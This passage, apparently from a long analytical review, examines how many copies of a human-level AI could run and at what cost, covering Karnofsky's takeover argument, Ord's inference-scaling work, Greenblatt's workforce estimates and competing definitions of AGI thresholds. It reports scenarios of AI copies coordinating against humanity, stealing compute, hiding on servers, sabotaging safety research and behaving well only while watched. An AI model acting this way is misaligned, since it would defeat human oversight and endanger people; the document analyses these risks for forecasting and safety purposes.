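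Amodei's 2026 essay asks readers to imagine how a national security adviser would react to a new country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who think ten times as fast as people in other countries. He thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. This is weaker support for Karnofsky's view than it may seem, because Amodei's geniuses are smarter than people as well as numerous.

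### What the figures assume

The hardware that trained a model can run a large workforce of copies only if running a copy takes much less computation than training the model. In Karnofsky's figures, training takes as much computation as running one copy for 317 million years. A person is ready to work after about 20 years. If a machine could learn as efficiently, the computation that trained it would run only 20 copies for a year. The workforce is large because machines learn so inefficiently. More efficient training would not necessarily be safer, though, because a company with fewer chips could then build the system, and a company with many chips could still run as many copies as its chips allowed.

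The calculations also assume that the training hardware is available once training ends, but its owner may want it for serving customers, running experiments or training the next model. Aschenbrenner would reserve some chips for experiments and training, while Karnofsky's headline figure assumes that the training hardware only runs copies of the system. Davidson notes that the hardware could not store 300,000 separate sets of weights, so each stored set would have to work on many tasks at once.

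The view also assumes that each copy can replace a whole worker. Karnofsky and Davidson build this into their definitions of the system, so their calculations cannot test it. If a copy could do only 90% of a researcher's job, people would have to do the rest, and the number of people would limit how many copies were useful. Aschenbrenner accepts that the last part of the job may be hard to automate but guesses that the delay would be only a couple of years. Even if each copy could replace a whole worker, doubling the number of copies might not double the work done.

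Karnofsky's conclusion, unlike Davidson's or Aschenbrenner's, also requires the copies to act together against people. He responds to the hope that rival companies' systems would keep one another in check by saying that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. His argument holds only if most of the AIs are on the same side. If half of the copies sided with people, people would also have a huge army. Even copies of one model could diverge after further training for different jobs.

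*Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) is an interview in which Karnofsky said that the whole case for extreme concern holds even on the assumption "that AI will never be smarter than a human". He also saw hope in the numbers, because many roughly human-level systems could do the equivalent of thousands of years of safety research in a few months, if they were not yet able or willing to sabotage it. In that outcome, safe systems would outnumber dangerous ones and help people to stop them. Karnofsky reminded listeners that he is married to the president of Anthropic, which is relevant to his views on AI companies.

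### Putting the workforce to use

Even if hundreds of millions of copies appeared within a year, they would be hard to put to work. The head of an accounting firm with a million new accountants would have to decide what each one should do, who should supervise whom, and how to keep them from duplicating work. Ideas also take time to become products, because a new drug or machine has to be designed, tested, approved, manufactured and sold. The first company to build human-level AI might have only six months to two years to do this before rivals caught up.

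Governments would probably intervene in the meantime. A government that feared a rival's human-level AI might try to steal or sabotage it, and the developer's own government might take over the project and assign the copies to surveillance, mining or drones instead of the research and trading that Karnofsky imagines. His calculation gives how many copies the hardware can run, but not who would control them or what they would do.

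Some of these objections have good answers. Situational Awareness points out that a company can train one copy and replicate it instead of training a million recruits, and some copies can manage others. AI research needs few factories, so companies could probably use a large workforce there first. Political rivalry could also make matters worse, since a government protecting its data centres against foreign attack might build the kind of refuge a hostile population of copies would need. A takeover would not require useful work from every copy either. If 1% of Karnofsky's 317 million contributed, they would do the work of more than three million people.

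The objection about physical delays is harder to answer. If a company needs years to turn a design into a working product, copies building an army of robots would face the same wait. In Karnofsky's account, they can shorten it by recruiting people or taking over existing weapons, which depends on how many people they can persuade and how well others protect the weapons, respectively. The objection is therefore stronger against a takeover within a year or two than against the possibility of a takeover at any time.

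### The price behind the number

An hour on a given set of chips costs about the same whatever the chips compute, so running 317 million copies for a year on the training hardware would cost about as much as the training itself. If training cost $100 billion, each copy would cost about $315 a year, or less than four cents an hour. Karnofsky does not state a price per copy, but running that many copies on that budget requires one this low.

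The table keeps the training run at 10^30 operations and $100 billion, and changes only how much computation a copy needs.

| Operations per second for one copy | Copies that can run for a year | Cost of one copy per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Karnofsky's figure) | 317 million | $0.04 |
| 10^15 | 32 million | $0.36 |
| 10^17 | 317,000 | $36 |
| 10^19 | 3,200 | $3,600 |

If each AI worker costs $36 an hour to run, the system's owner has a workforce the size of a very large company's. That workforce could do serious damage if it acted together, but it equals about 0.006% of the world's working-age population. At $3,600 an hour, the owner has a few thousand workers.

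The price of running a copy also affects how the number of copies grows. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money and rent hardware for more copies, which works only if each one earns more than it costs to run. At four cents an hour, almost any paid work would cover the cost. At $36, a copy needs skilled work, and at $3,600 very few jobs would pay enough. Copies that steal computing power do not need to earn money, but they still have to fit on the machines they take over. A server that performs 10^15 operations a second could host ten of Karnofsky's copies, whereas one copy from the $36 row would need 100 such servers.

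A high price would not remove the danger permanently. Each tenfold fall in the cost of running a copy lets its owner run ten times as many for the same money, so five such falls would turn 3,200 copies into about 320 million.

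## The view that the first human-level systems will be few and expensive

Karnofsky's estimate of hundreds of millions of copies depends on a price of a few cents an hour for each one. People who hold a third view accept his method but dispute the price, because developers have changed how they improve their models. For years developers did this mainly by spending more on pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its score on a hard mathematics test rose with the amount of inference compute it used on each question.

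In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord set out what would follow if developers kept improving models by using more inference. In an interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, he compared pre-training to sending an employee through school and university, and inference to the time the employee gets for each job. Somebody with 1,000 minutes to write a report can draft, criticise and rewrite it, and will usually do better than somebody with ten. However, the employer pays for the schooling only once but has to pay for the extra time on every report.

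### Fewer copies at a higher price

Suppose the accounting model matches a competent accountant only when it reasons for 100 times as long about each task. The developer's chips can then handle only 1% as many tasks at once, and each task costs 100 times as much. This would change Karnofsky's figures from 317 million copies at about four cents an hour to about 3.2 million at $3.60. Another hundredfold increase in reasoning time would leave about 32,000 copies at $360 an hour, which is more than most professionals cost.

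Ord notes that one can equally count the loss as a drop in speed rather than in the number of copies. Amodei's copies work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so after a hundredfold rise in inference they would work at between a tenth of human speed and full human speed. The total amount of work is the same either way.

Ord offers a rule of thumb for how much extra inference can replace pre-training, measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

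effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Ten times as much inference therefore improves a model about as much as five times as much pre-training (10^0.7). To match a tenfold increase in pre-training, a developer needs about 27 times as much inference (10^(1/0.7)). But a model pre-trained with ten times the compute would also cost more to run, about 3.2 times as much per token under the Chinchilla rule that Davidson used. The inference route thus costs about 8.5 times as much per task as the training route (27 / 3.2), close to the tenfold figure that Ord gave Wiblin.

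In the interview he applied the tenfold figure to what he called GPT-6 level, meaning 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute. A system that would cost $1 an hour if developers reached that level by pre-training would cost $10,000 an hour if they reached it by inference alone.

This result depends heavily on the coefficient of 0.7. The studies behind it found that ten times as much inference has the same effect as three to ten times as much pre-training, which corresponds to a coefficient between 0.5 and 1. With a coefficient of 1, the dollar-an-hour system would cost about $100 an hour, and with 0.5 it would cost $1 million an hour. The second case is probably infeasible, because it needs 100 million times as much inference per task. Ord (2025) says in a revised version of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. Past that point, extra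 spending brings no improvement until researchers find better methods.

### Whether the gains come from longer reasoning

The argument assumes that pre-training has stalled or slowed. In February 2025 Ord supposed that it might have stalled at about the level of GPT-4, and in the October revision he changed this to about the level of GPT-5.

Ord also tried to measure how much longer reasoning contributes, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model he assumed it was developed from. He estimated what Sonnet 3.7 would have scored with only as many tokens as the earlier model used, then credited the improvement up to that score to training and the rest to longer reasoning. On a set of hard mathematics problems, training added 6 percentage points and reasoning chains up to 30 times as long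 added 28, or 82% of the gain. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on a science test and 92% on a mathematics competition. The comparison covers one pair of models from one company, and Ord thought it more important to find out what happens between one generation of reasoning models and the next.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that a rising cost per task can mislead. A model that moves from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks uses more compute on each, but a person would also take longer. If a one-hour task costs $5 and an eight-hour task costs $40, a human-equivalent hour still costs $5. Only a rise in that hourly price brings AI closer to costing more than a person. The post suggests that most progress in 2025 probably happened without such a rise, but illustrates this with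 invented data. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* reports moderate evidence that hourly prices were going up.

### Time to study the first systems

If the first human-level systems cost much less than people, their developer could put them to work at once, make a large profit and spend it on chips for more copies. Ord argues that a high price could delay this loop. Human-level systems might for a while cost more than the people they could replace. Researchers could then study them, and politicians could see them at work, before they had transformed society. He suggested to Wiblin that a six-hour demonstration at the UN General Assembly could be worthwhile even at $1 million an hour. The systems would then spread gradually as the price fell from $10,000 an hour to $5,000 and $1,000, with new customers at each step.

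Wiblin concluded, reassuringly, that there would not at first be enough compute in the world to run the copies a rogue AI would need for a rebellion. He guessed that prices fall by a factor of a little less than ten each year. At roughly that rate, somebody who pays $10,000 an hour today can study systems that will cost $10 an hour in three years. Ord cautioned that prices will eventually stop falling, perhaps while the systems are still too expensive for almost all work.

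Testing such systems would also be expensive. Running 1,000 tests for escapes, each covering ten hours of human work at $10,000 an hour, would cost $100 million. A large developer could afford that, but most outside testers probably could not, and the developer might not tell them that the system exists. Ord's greatest worry about unequal access was that a company or its government would use a million times the usual inference on its own important work. He wants regulators to ask what companies' best internal models can do, because rules that cover only released models would miss this internal use.

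### When companies spend the inference on training

Ord's conclusion is different if companies use the extra inference during training. A model that reasons at length can produce better proofs and programs than it could write without that reasoning. Its developer can train a new model on the best of them, so that the new model gives equally good answers with much less reasoning, and then repeat the cycle.

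DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in this way. Its neural network chose moves by something like intuition, and a search procedure looked ahead by running the network thousands of times. After every 25,000 games against itself, the training process adjusted the network to predict the moves that the network and the search had chosen together. Within 72 hours the program could win by 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days the network could play without search at about the level of a human professional. DeepMind had used the computation for training, so the resulting player needed little to run.

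If this worked for language models, the large workforce would return, because the finished model would need little inference for each task. Ord expects less warning in this case, since the expensive systems would stay inside the company and outsiders would first see the cheap ones. He also thinks artificial general intelligence could arrive sooner. But he does not know whether the method would work, and in October 2025 he saw the lack of any known success with language models as evidence against it.

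*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025) argued that Karnofsky's scenario was much less plausible if the first human-level systems cost as much to run as o3, a successor to o1. At its highest setting, o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle. The essayist Gwern replied that much of the point of such a model is to generate training data for the next one, and he thought companies were already using models this way. A company whose model costs 1,000 times too much to run has a reason to keep it private and go on training better models until the cost falls to 100 times too much, then ten times, and then to no more than before.

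### Greenblatt's 20,000 human-equivalents

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimated the size of a scarce workforce in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. He supposed that systems as capable as the top human experts arrive in about three years and cost ten times as much as those experts. OpenAI was spending about $5 billion a year on compute, or $570,000 an hour. If that triples every year, it reaches about $15 million an hour after three years. He put the cost of a human expert at $300 an hour, which makes the AI $3,000. The calculation is

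$15 million / $300 / 10 × 4 = 20,000 human-equivalents

The 4 accounts for the longer hours that software can work, so about 5,000 human-equivalents are running at any moment.

Karnofsky's 317 million copies are also a count at one moment, and they number about 63,000 times as many as Greenblatt's, though Karnofsky's budget is no larger. The $100 billion training run used earlier to price his copies comes to $11.4 million an hour over a year. The workforces differ in size because a copy costs four cents an hour in Karnofsky's case and $3,000 in Greenblatt's. Greenblatt assumed the tenfold cost and did not derive it, and he called the calculation "low-effort". If the AI cost the same as an expert, Greenblatt's budget would buy 200,000 human-equivalents, and at a tenth of an expert's cost it would buy 2 million.

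In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), Greenblatt guessed that a company whose AI had fully automated AI research could run 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, or 1 million human-equivalents. The speed figure includes longer hours and better coordination as well as faster thinking. The total is 50 times his earlier estimate of 20,000 human-equivalents, which was for a somewhat different milestone.

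### How long the scarcity lasts

Greenblatt expected the number of human-equivalents to grow quickly. He judged GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to be roughly as capable as GPT-4 at about a hundredth of the cost some 18 months later, an efficiency gain of about 20 times a year. He acknowledged that he had picked a striking example, but expected AI research to speed up once AI systems were doing much of it. With a gain of 50 times a year, 20,000 human-equivalents would become 1 million in a year. In reply to a reader, he said that a period of scarcity lasting three months or less seemed plausible.

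The two statements imply different rates. The table starts from his 20,000 human-equivalents at ten times human cost and keeps the budget fixed at $15 million an hour.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time until the AI costs the same as an expert | Human-equivalents after one year | Time to reach Karnofsky's 317 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 12 months | 200,000 | 4.8 years |
| 20 times | 9 months | 400,000 | 3.7 years |
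| 50 times | 7 months | 1 million | 2.8 years |
| 10,000 times | 3 months | 200 million | 1.2 years |

If the scarce period ends when the AI becomes as cheap as an expert, it lasts three months only at the rate in the last row. Greenblatt may have meant a looser endpoint. At Wiblin's slower rate, people would remain cheaper than the AI for about a year, and it would take nearly five years to reach a workforce of the size Karnofsky describes.

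Greenblatt disagreed with the reader's suggestion that a delay of only three months would make little strategic difference. After the price of expert-level work falls, a company can still spend $3,000 an hour on a single copy, which might then be substantially better than any expert. So by the time expert-level copies are abundant, a few much stronger ones may also exist, which he thought could bring additional risks.

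### Supervision and takeover while copies are scarce

Scarcity would limit the number of copies without anyone having to impose a limit, which supports the view that human-level systems can be managed as people are. With one hour of checking for every eight hours of work, as before, Greenblatt's 20,000 human-equivalents need 2,500 full-time checkers, who add only about 1% to the cost of the AI even at $300 an hour. If efficiency improves 50-fold in a year, there are 1 million human-equivalents, and the 125,000 checkers they need add more than 60%.

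Leike's plan to have AI systems help with the checking would need to work by then. Studying the scarce systems might help researchers develop it, but the systems' behaviour in that period could be misleading. Wiblin remarked that a model inclined to take over would probably realise that it could not yet succeed. It would then have a reason to behave well while researchers were watching.

Scarcity also means that the many copies in Karnofsky's argument would not exist at first. A copy that cost $3,000 an hour to run could not earn enough to cover that cost and could not easily hide on stolen servers, but both obstacles shrink as the price falls.

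A company could also run many weaker systems alongside the few expensive ones. The reader who questioned Greenblatt imagined systems that had at least human skill but cost 1% as much as a person. At $3 an hour each, $15 million would run 5 million of them at once for an hour. If they were capable enough to carry out a takeover together, the high price of the best systems would offer little protection.

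A high price gives only partial protection against theft. Ord argues that stolen weights are worth less to a thief who must pay for a lot of inference at each use. His October revision makes an exception for a thief who needs very good performance on only a few tasks, such as finding the information needed to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. Such a thief could spend heavily on a single answer and would not need a workforce.

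## The view that thresholds should state time, number and cost

Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies and Greenblatt's 20,000 human-equivalents could both be called "human-level". Some researchers avoid this ambiguity by including figures for time, number or cost in the threshold, so that people who agree that a system has crossed it have roughly the same thing in mind. These researchers disagree about which figures to include.

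### An older argument about speed and size

Philosophers faced a version of this problem when they debated whether intelligent behaviour proves intelligence. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to an hour long. When a person types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints its next line. The machine would pass for a person for an hour, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

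The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took up the example in "Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity" (2011). If the person types 100 words and has only ten sensible choices for each, the table needs 10^100 entries, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. A large enough table can imitate any conversation of fixed length if resources don't matter, so Aaronson is interested in whether a program can hold the conversation with time and memory that grow modestly as the conversation gets longer.

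Daniel Dennett made a similar point about time in "Fast Thinking" (1987), a reply to John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. Dennett pointed out that anybody working through such rules by hand would be far too slow to hold a conversation. He argued that a creature that cannot make sense of its surroundings in time to act on them is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is. Speed may not settle whether something thinks, since a computer could follow the same rules quickly, but Dennett's point holds for an employer or a government, which mostly wants to know what a system can get done.

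### Ngo's scale of human working time

Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) proposed replacing the single threshold with a time scale. On this scale, a t-AGI does better at most cognitive tasks than most human experts "who are given time t to perform the task". A one-second AGI beats experts at trivia and at recognising whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI beats them at diagnosing patients or giving legal opinions, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup or supervising a large project. Ngo thought a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because people can almost always split longer projects into parts. He judged the systems of the time to be one-second AGIs, close to one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from one-hour AGIs.

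He added a second number to describe superhuman systems. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n people who work together on a task for time t. By superintelligence he usually means a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform all of humanity working together for a year.

Both numbers describe the people, not the AI. When a reader of the post objected that it would be "cheating" to hold the person to one second, Ngo replied that this was the point, because the scale compares what an AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time. The accounting model passes at one week if its accounts are better than most experts' accounts, whether it takes two weeks or 48 minutes to do one week's accounts. The number n doesn't limit how many copies can run, so a company could use a million of them against a group of ten people.

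So t measures how demanding a task is by how long it takes people. METR's time horizons do the same. Hendrycks and colleagues instead measure the machine's speed, comparing it with that of the average well-educated adult, but speed makes up only 10 of the 100 points in their test, so an extremely slow system could still score 90.

Ngo's scale also counts time only from when the task is set. The same reader objected that a leading string theorist can answer some questions in a second only because of years of earlier thought, so a one-second task may be far beyond any one-second AGI. In his own career, he had puzzled for a month or two over a new kind of lidar, a laser-based sensor, until he could immediately list the consequences of a design change. Ngo replied that if the task is to spend a month doing new research on lidar, his scale already calls for a one-month AGI. He considered it unfair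 to test an AI on the specific questions that one expert has been studying. The reply works for most purposes, but an employer who hires an experienced engineer is paying for that kind of preparation.

### A workforce that the developer could run

AI 2027's forecasters needed a milestone for the point at which AI starts to speed up AI research substantially. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI system that would let the company run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its compute budget. On average, each agent must finish the coding tasks of AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer, though it need not write or "think" 30 times faster. The agents must be able to work in any researcher's area of expertise, but they do not have to choose which experiments to run.

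The definition does not give a price, but it implies one. Let C be the company's compute budget per hour and E the number of its engineers. The agents have to do the work of 30 × 30 × E engineers for 0.05 × C, so a human-equivalent hour can cost at most

0.05C / 900E = C / 18,000E

A company that spends $1 million an hour on compute and employs 500 research engineers would need 15,000 agents, which together do the work of 450,000 engineers. It could pay at most 11 cents for each hour of an engineer's work. If the company doubled its compute budget, the maximum would rise to 22 cents, and a system that had narrowly failed could pass without any change to the model. If the company doubled its engineering staff instead, the maximum would halve.

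Lifland and Jurkovic treated gains in cost and speed as a separate step, which begins once AI can do the work at human cost and speed. Lifland's central estimate of the step's length was 6.9 months at the 2024 rate of progress, with an 80% range from one month to four years, and Jurkovic's was six months. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which contributed to the forecast, estimated 13.5 months. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch explained that the other forecasters had relied on token costs falling about 50-fold a year, while his team expected a fall closer to tenfold.

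By December 2025 the group behind *AI 2027* preferred a weaker milestone. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an "automated coder" as an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. In the version its model uses, the company progresses as fast with the AIs and no human coders as it would with its human coders and no AI. The company can still spend 5% of its compute on the AIs, but the definition no longer includes the multiples of 30. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) restates the milestone as the point at which the company, forced to choose, would dismiss its whole software engineering staff before it gave up AI for that work.

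In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Filan first took the superhuman coder to be an AI that would match the existing staff if it ran 30 times faster and in 30 times the number, which would make it easier to reach than the automated coder. Lifland explained that the multiples apply to the people in the comparison. The test is whether the company would be indifferent between the AI and a workforce with 30 copies of every engineer, each sped up 30 times. For the automated coder, the comparison is with the engineers the company actually has.

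### Price limits for expert work

Greenblatt's threshold, "top-human-expert-dominating AI" (TEDAI), is AI that strictly dominates top human experts in virtually all cognitive tasks, by which he means anything a person could do by remote work. It must finish the tasks at least twice as fast as the experts and cost no more than five times as much. The experts may use only AI that was available by January 2023, since otherwise they could hand all the work to the AI they are being compared with and tie with it.

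For systems below that level, he prefers to measure how much faster an AI company's employees would have to work without the AI to be as useful for AI research as they are with it. A "3x AI" makes them as useful as if they worked three times as fast. The company may spend as much on running the AI as it pays in salaries, and it can use that budget for a few fast copies, many slow ones or a mixture.

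Another definition, from an essay contest held by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, describes AI that can quickly and affordably learn nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks and perform them "at roughly human cost or less". In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) interpreted that cost as $25 an hour, including the cost of running the AI, a share of its training cost, and a robot body where the work needs one. They deliberately chose a high figure, above the 90th percentile of human labour income, so that their argument would not depend on a narrow reading of the contest rules. They also required that the systems be in use at scale by 2043. Under their criteria, an AI as intelligent as a person that wrote best-selling books and advised governments would not count if it needed unusually large computing resources.

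"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" multiplies the probabilities of ten steps to estimate a 0.4% chance that such AI will exist by 2043. The two steps about inventing the algorithms and getting AI to learn faster than people have a combined probability of 24%. The five about avoiding regulation, deliberate delay, wars, pandemics and depressions have a combined probability of 38%. The other three are running costs below $25 an hour (16%), cheap and capable robots (60%), and mass production of chips and power (46%), which together come to about 4%. The forecast therefore depends more on cost and scale than on whether anyone will build a machine as capable as a person. Without the three steps about cost and scale, the estimate would be about 9%, though this is only a rough figure because each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

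### One system, several verdicts

AI Futures Project also uses the name TED-AI for an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but its model uses a different test from Greenblatt's. The system must be able to automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It does not have to do them all at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them on half of the country's AI computing capacity.

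| Threshold | Capability | Time | Number | Cost | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-AGI | Beats most experts at most cognitive tasks | Experts get time t; no limit for the AI | Open | Open | Open |
| (t,n)-AGI | Beats any group of n people | The group gets time t; no limit for the AI | n people; copies open | Open | Open |
| Superhuman coder | Does any coding task in AI research | 30 times faster than the best engineer | 30 agents per engineer | Implied by the compute share | 5% of the company's |
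| Automated coder | Replaces the company's coding staff | No separate speed | Enough to replace the staff | Implied by the compute share | 5% of the company's |
| TEDAI (Greenblatt) | Beats top experts at virtually all remote work | At least 2 times faster | Open | At most 5 times the expert's | Open |
| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | Can do 95% of US remote jobs | Three months to prepare; speed open | Any 10% of those jobs at once | Open | 50% of US AI compute |
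| Transformative AGI (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders) | Does nearly all valuable tasks, including physical ones | In use by 2043; speed of work open | In use at scale | $25 an hour | Open |

Each threshold can be applied to the same hypothetical system. It beats top experts at any remote work, including projects that take them a year, but it has no robot body. Each copy works at ten times human speed. A human-equivalent needs 10^17 operations per second and costs $36 an hour, as in one row of the earlier table of prices for Karnofsky's copies. Its developer is the company with 500 engineers and a compute budget of $1 million an hour.

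| Threshold | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One-year AGI | Passes | It beats experts who have a year |
| Superhuman coder | Fails | $50,000 an hour buys 139 copies at 10 times human speed; it needs 15,000 at 30 times |
| Automated coder | Passes | The same money buys 1,389 human-equivalents around the clock, against 500 engineers |
| TEDAI (Greenblatt) | Passes | It is 10 times faster, and $36 is far below the $300 Greenblatt assumed for an expert |
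| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | Fails | It lacks the computing capacity for 10% of remote jobs |
| Transformative AGI | Fails | It costs more than $25 an hour and cannot do physical work |

The system passes Greenblatt's threshold, which has no requirement on number, but fails the one with almost the same name. Suppose 50 million American jobs can be done remotely. A tenth of them is 5 million full-time jobs, or about 1.2 million human-equivalents running around the clock. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10^22 operations per second for the world's AI computing capacity in 2025. Even if all of it were in the United States, half would run only 50,000 human-equivalents, about a twenty-fourth of the number the second threshold requires.

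To become a superhuman coder, this system would need a roughly 320-fold fall in price and copies three times as fast. The price would fall that far in about two and a half years at the tenfold annual fall that FutureSearch expected, or in about a year and a half at the 50-fold rate. At a smaller company with the same 500 engineers but a compute budget of $50,000 an hour, 5% of the budget would buy 69 human-equivalents. Running day and night, they would do the work of only about 290 full-time engineers, so the same model would not be an automated coder there.

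Each threshold was built for a different question, so none of these results is a mistake. Someone forecasting the speed of AI research cares about one company's budget, while an economist cares about wages. But readers told only that "the AI has reached expert level" can't tell which tests the system would fail.

### Ngo's reason for leaving compute out

Ngo considered adding computing resources to his scale but decided against it. He thought the principled approach would be to ask what fraction of the world's compute a task needs. But in most cases he expected the bottleneck to be whether an AI can do the task at all. He wrote that an AI that can do it will almost always need only a negligible proportion of the world's compute.

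One copy would use only a small share of the world's computing capacity, even at a very high price. At the hardware prices above, a copy that costs $10,000 an hour, the figure Ord used for an expensive human-level system, performs about 2.8 × 10^19 operations per second. That is less than 0.3% of the estimated world capacity of 10^22, but about 360 such copies would use all of it. Ngo's scale would therefore show that the system exists but not that the world could run only a few hundred copies.

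That omission matters if the task must be done many times. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divide the ways AI might threaten humanity into two kinds. In one, a superintelligent system carries out a single exceptional task, such as designing a virus or nanorobots for a decisive attack, and cost is irrelevant because it needs to succeed only once. In the other, AI does many ordinary tasks at large scale, and cost and number decide the outcome. A t-AGI scale is adequate for the first kind but a poor guide to Karnofsky's scenario, which depends on a large population of copies. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set a price because they took the contest to be about tasks done in bulk.

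The case for Ngo's choice is strongest if prices fall quickly, because systems can then do a task cheaply soon after they can do it at all.

### People who stay cheaper, and prices that move

Greenblatt intended TEDAI to mark the point at which human mental work is totally obsolete. One reader objected that an AI could meet the definition while costing five times as much as a person at some tasks, so employers would still hire people for those tasks.

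The reader also answered that AI systems are uneven, so an AI that costs five times as much as an expert at its worst task will probably be far superhuman at most others, where people really would be obsolete. On this argument, meeting the threshold would still be a sign of a very large change, but people would not be "totally" obsolete. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* reaches a related result for physical work, which Greenblatt's definition leaves out. In its model of economic growth, some physical tasks need so much computation that people keep doing them for long periods, and workers keep a share of income even as the economy grows. People keep doing these tasks forever only if the computation required is infinite or the supply of compute has a limit.

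A cost condition also depends on which prices are used, so the definition needs to include them. Greenblatt's definition originally required the AI to be twice as cheap as the expert, but he changed it when he saw that the AI's own success would affect the comparison. Once AI can replace experts, employers will bid up the price of compute and wages will fall, bringing the two costs closer together. Suppose an hour of expert-level work costs $50 from an AI and $100 from a person, which meets the original condition. If compute then doubles in price and wages drop by a fifth, the AI costs $100 and the person $80. The AI no longer meets the condition, although the model has not changed. A limit of five times the human cost leaves room for such changes. Greenblatt's alternative was to keep the condition "twice as cheap" but calculate it at the wages and compute prices that earlier trends would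 have produced.

The reader thought that this alternative would set the bar too low. Companies spend far less on compute than on human mental work. If they spent $1 on compute for every $100 they paid people, and each dollar of compute produced $2 worth of work, AI would add only $2 of work to people's $100. An AI that cost half as much as people for every task would then still leave them with nearly all the income from mental work, until companies built many more chips. A threshold that states a price but no number can therefore be met while AI does little of the work. Including a compute share, as in AI Futures Project's version of TED-AI, is one way to avoid this.

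In the same discussion, the reader raised the question of learning time by imagining an engineer deep in the chip supply chain who knows details of one operation that no AI knows. An AI might be able to take over the job after a month of the engineer's help, but not on its first day. Read literally, Greenblatt's definition would not be met until AI could do such jobs immediately, perhaps long after it had surpassed people at everything important. Greenblatt agreed that his wording left this open. He now means an AI that an employer would strictly prefer to any human expert, leaving aside narrow experience specific to the job. AI Futures Project deals with the same problem by allowing three months of preparation.

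### Asking what a company would give up

AI Futures Project's newer milestone, the automated coder, avoids several of these difficulties. It doesn't require anyone to choose a multiple such as 30, or to decide in advance whether the work should come from many slow copies or a few fast ones. The company only has to judge whether it would do better without its engineers or without its AI. AI Futures Project says this milestone has a weaker efficiency requirement than the older one, and Lifland told Filan only that there were various reasons for the change.

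The choice is hypothetical, however, and companies rarely face it. Filan pointed out that by the time a company might face it, its engineers would be using AI for much of their work, so taking AI away would disrupt them. Lifland answered that one should imagine the engineers lose no time adjusting to working without it. He added that people would still be useful after the milestone, since reaching it shows only that the company could replace them if it had to.

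A reader complained on AI Futures Project's blog that the milestone's meaning was still unclear and called layoffs a terrible metric, because labour laws affect when companies can dismiss people. The reader suggested watching instead for when a company's spending on AI approaches its spending on software engineers' salaries. Labour laws make layoffs weaker evidence that the milestone has been reached, but they do not affect its definition, which concerns what a company would prefer rather than whom it dismisses.

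Spending is easier to observe, but it depends on both price and quantity. If an hour of AI coding falls from $10 to $5 and the company buys the same number of hours, its spending halves while the AI does the same amount of work. A company could also reach the payroll figure by buying a small amount of very expensive work. The payroll of 500 engineers paid $300 an hour would buy only 50 human-equivalents at $3,000 an hour.

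## How many copies existing computers could run

Karnofsky's estimate of hundreds of millions of copies and Greenblatt's of 20,000 human-equivalents were both for systems that nobody had built. In October 2025 Epoch AI made a similar estimate for an existing model, calculating how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy with GPT-5. Its central estimate was 7 million, more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. The figure covers only tasks that GPT-5 can already do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could take over 7 million jobs.

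### From chips to workers

Epoch AI began by estimating, in two ways, how many tokens GPT-5 generates in a day. For one estimate, it used press reports to put OpenAI's computing capacity at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of AI computing power). About 480,000 of these were running models for users. Epoch assumed that they achieved only 5% to 30% of their rated performance, or about 10^25 operations a day. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, that gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

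The other estimate started from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each comes to 16 trillion tokens. Other companies' software that calls OpenAI's models might add a quarter, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch combined the ranges from the two estimates and got a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

It cited Google's figure of 35 trillion tokens a day as some support. That support is weak, because Google counts the tokens its models process. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) considers it very likely that a later Google total includes the text people submit as well as the text the models write.

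The next step turns tokens into people. Epoch AI took a human thinking speed of about 380 words a minute, which is roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day:

19 trillion / 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers

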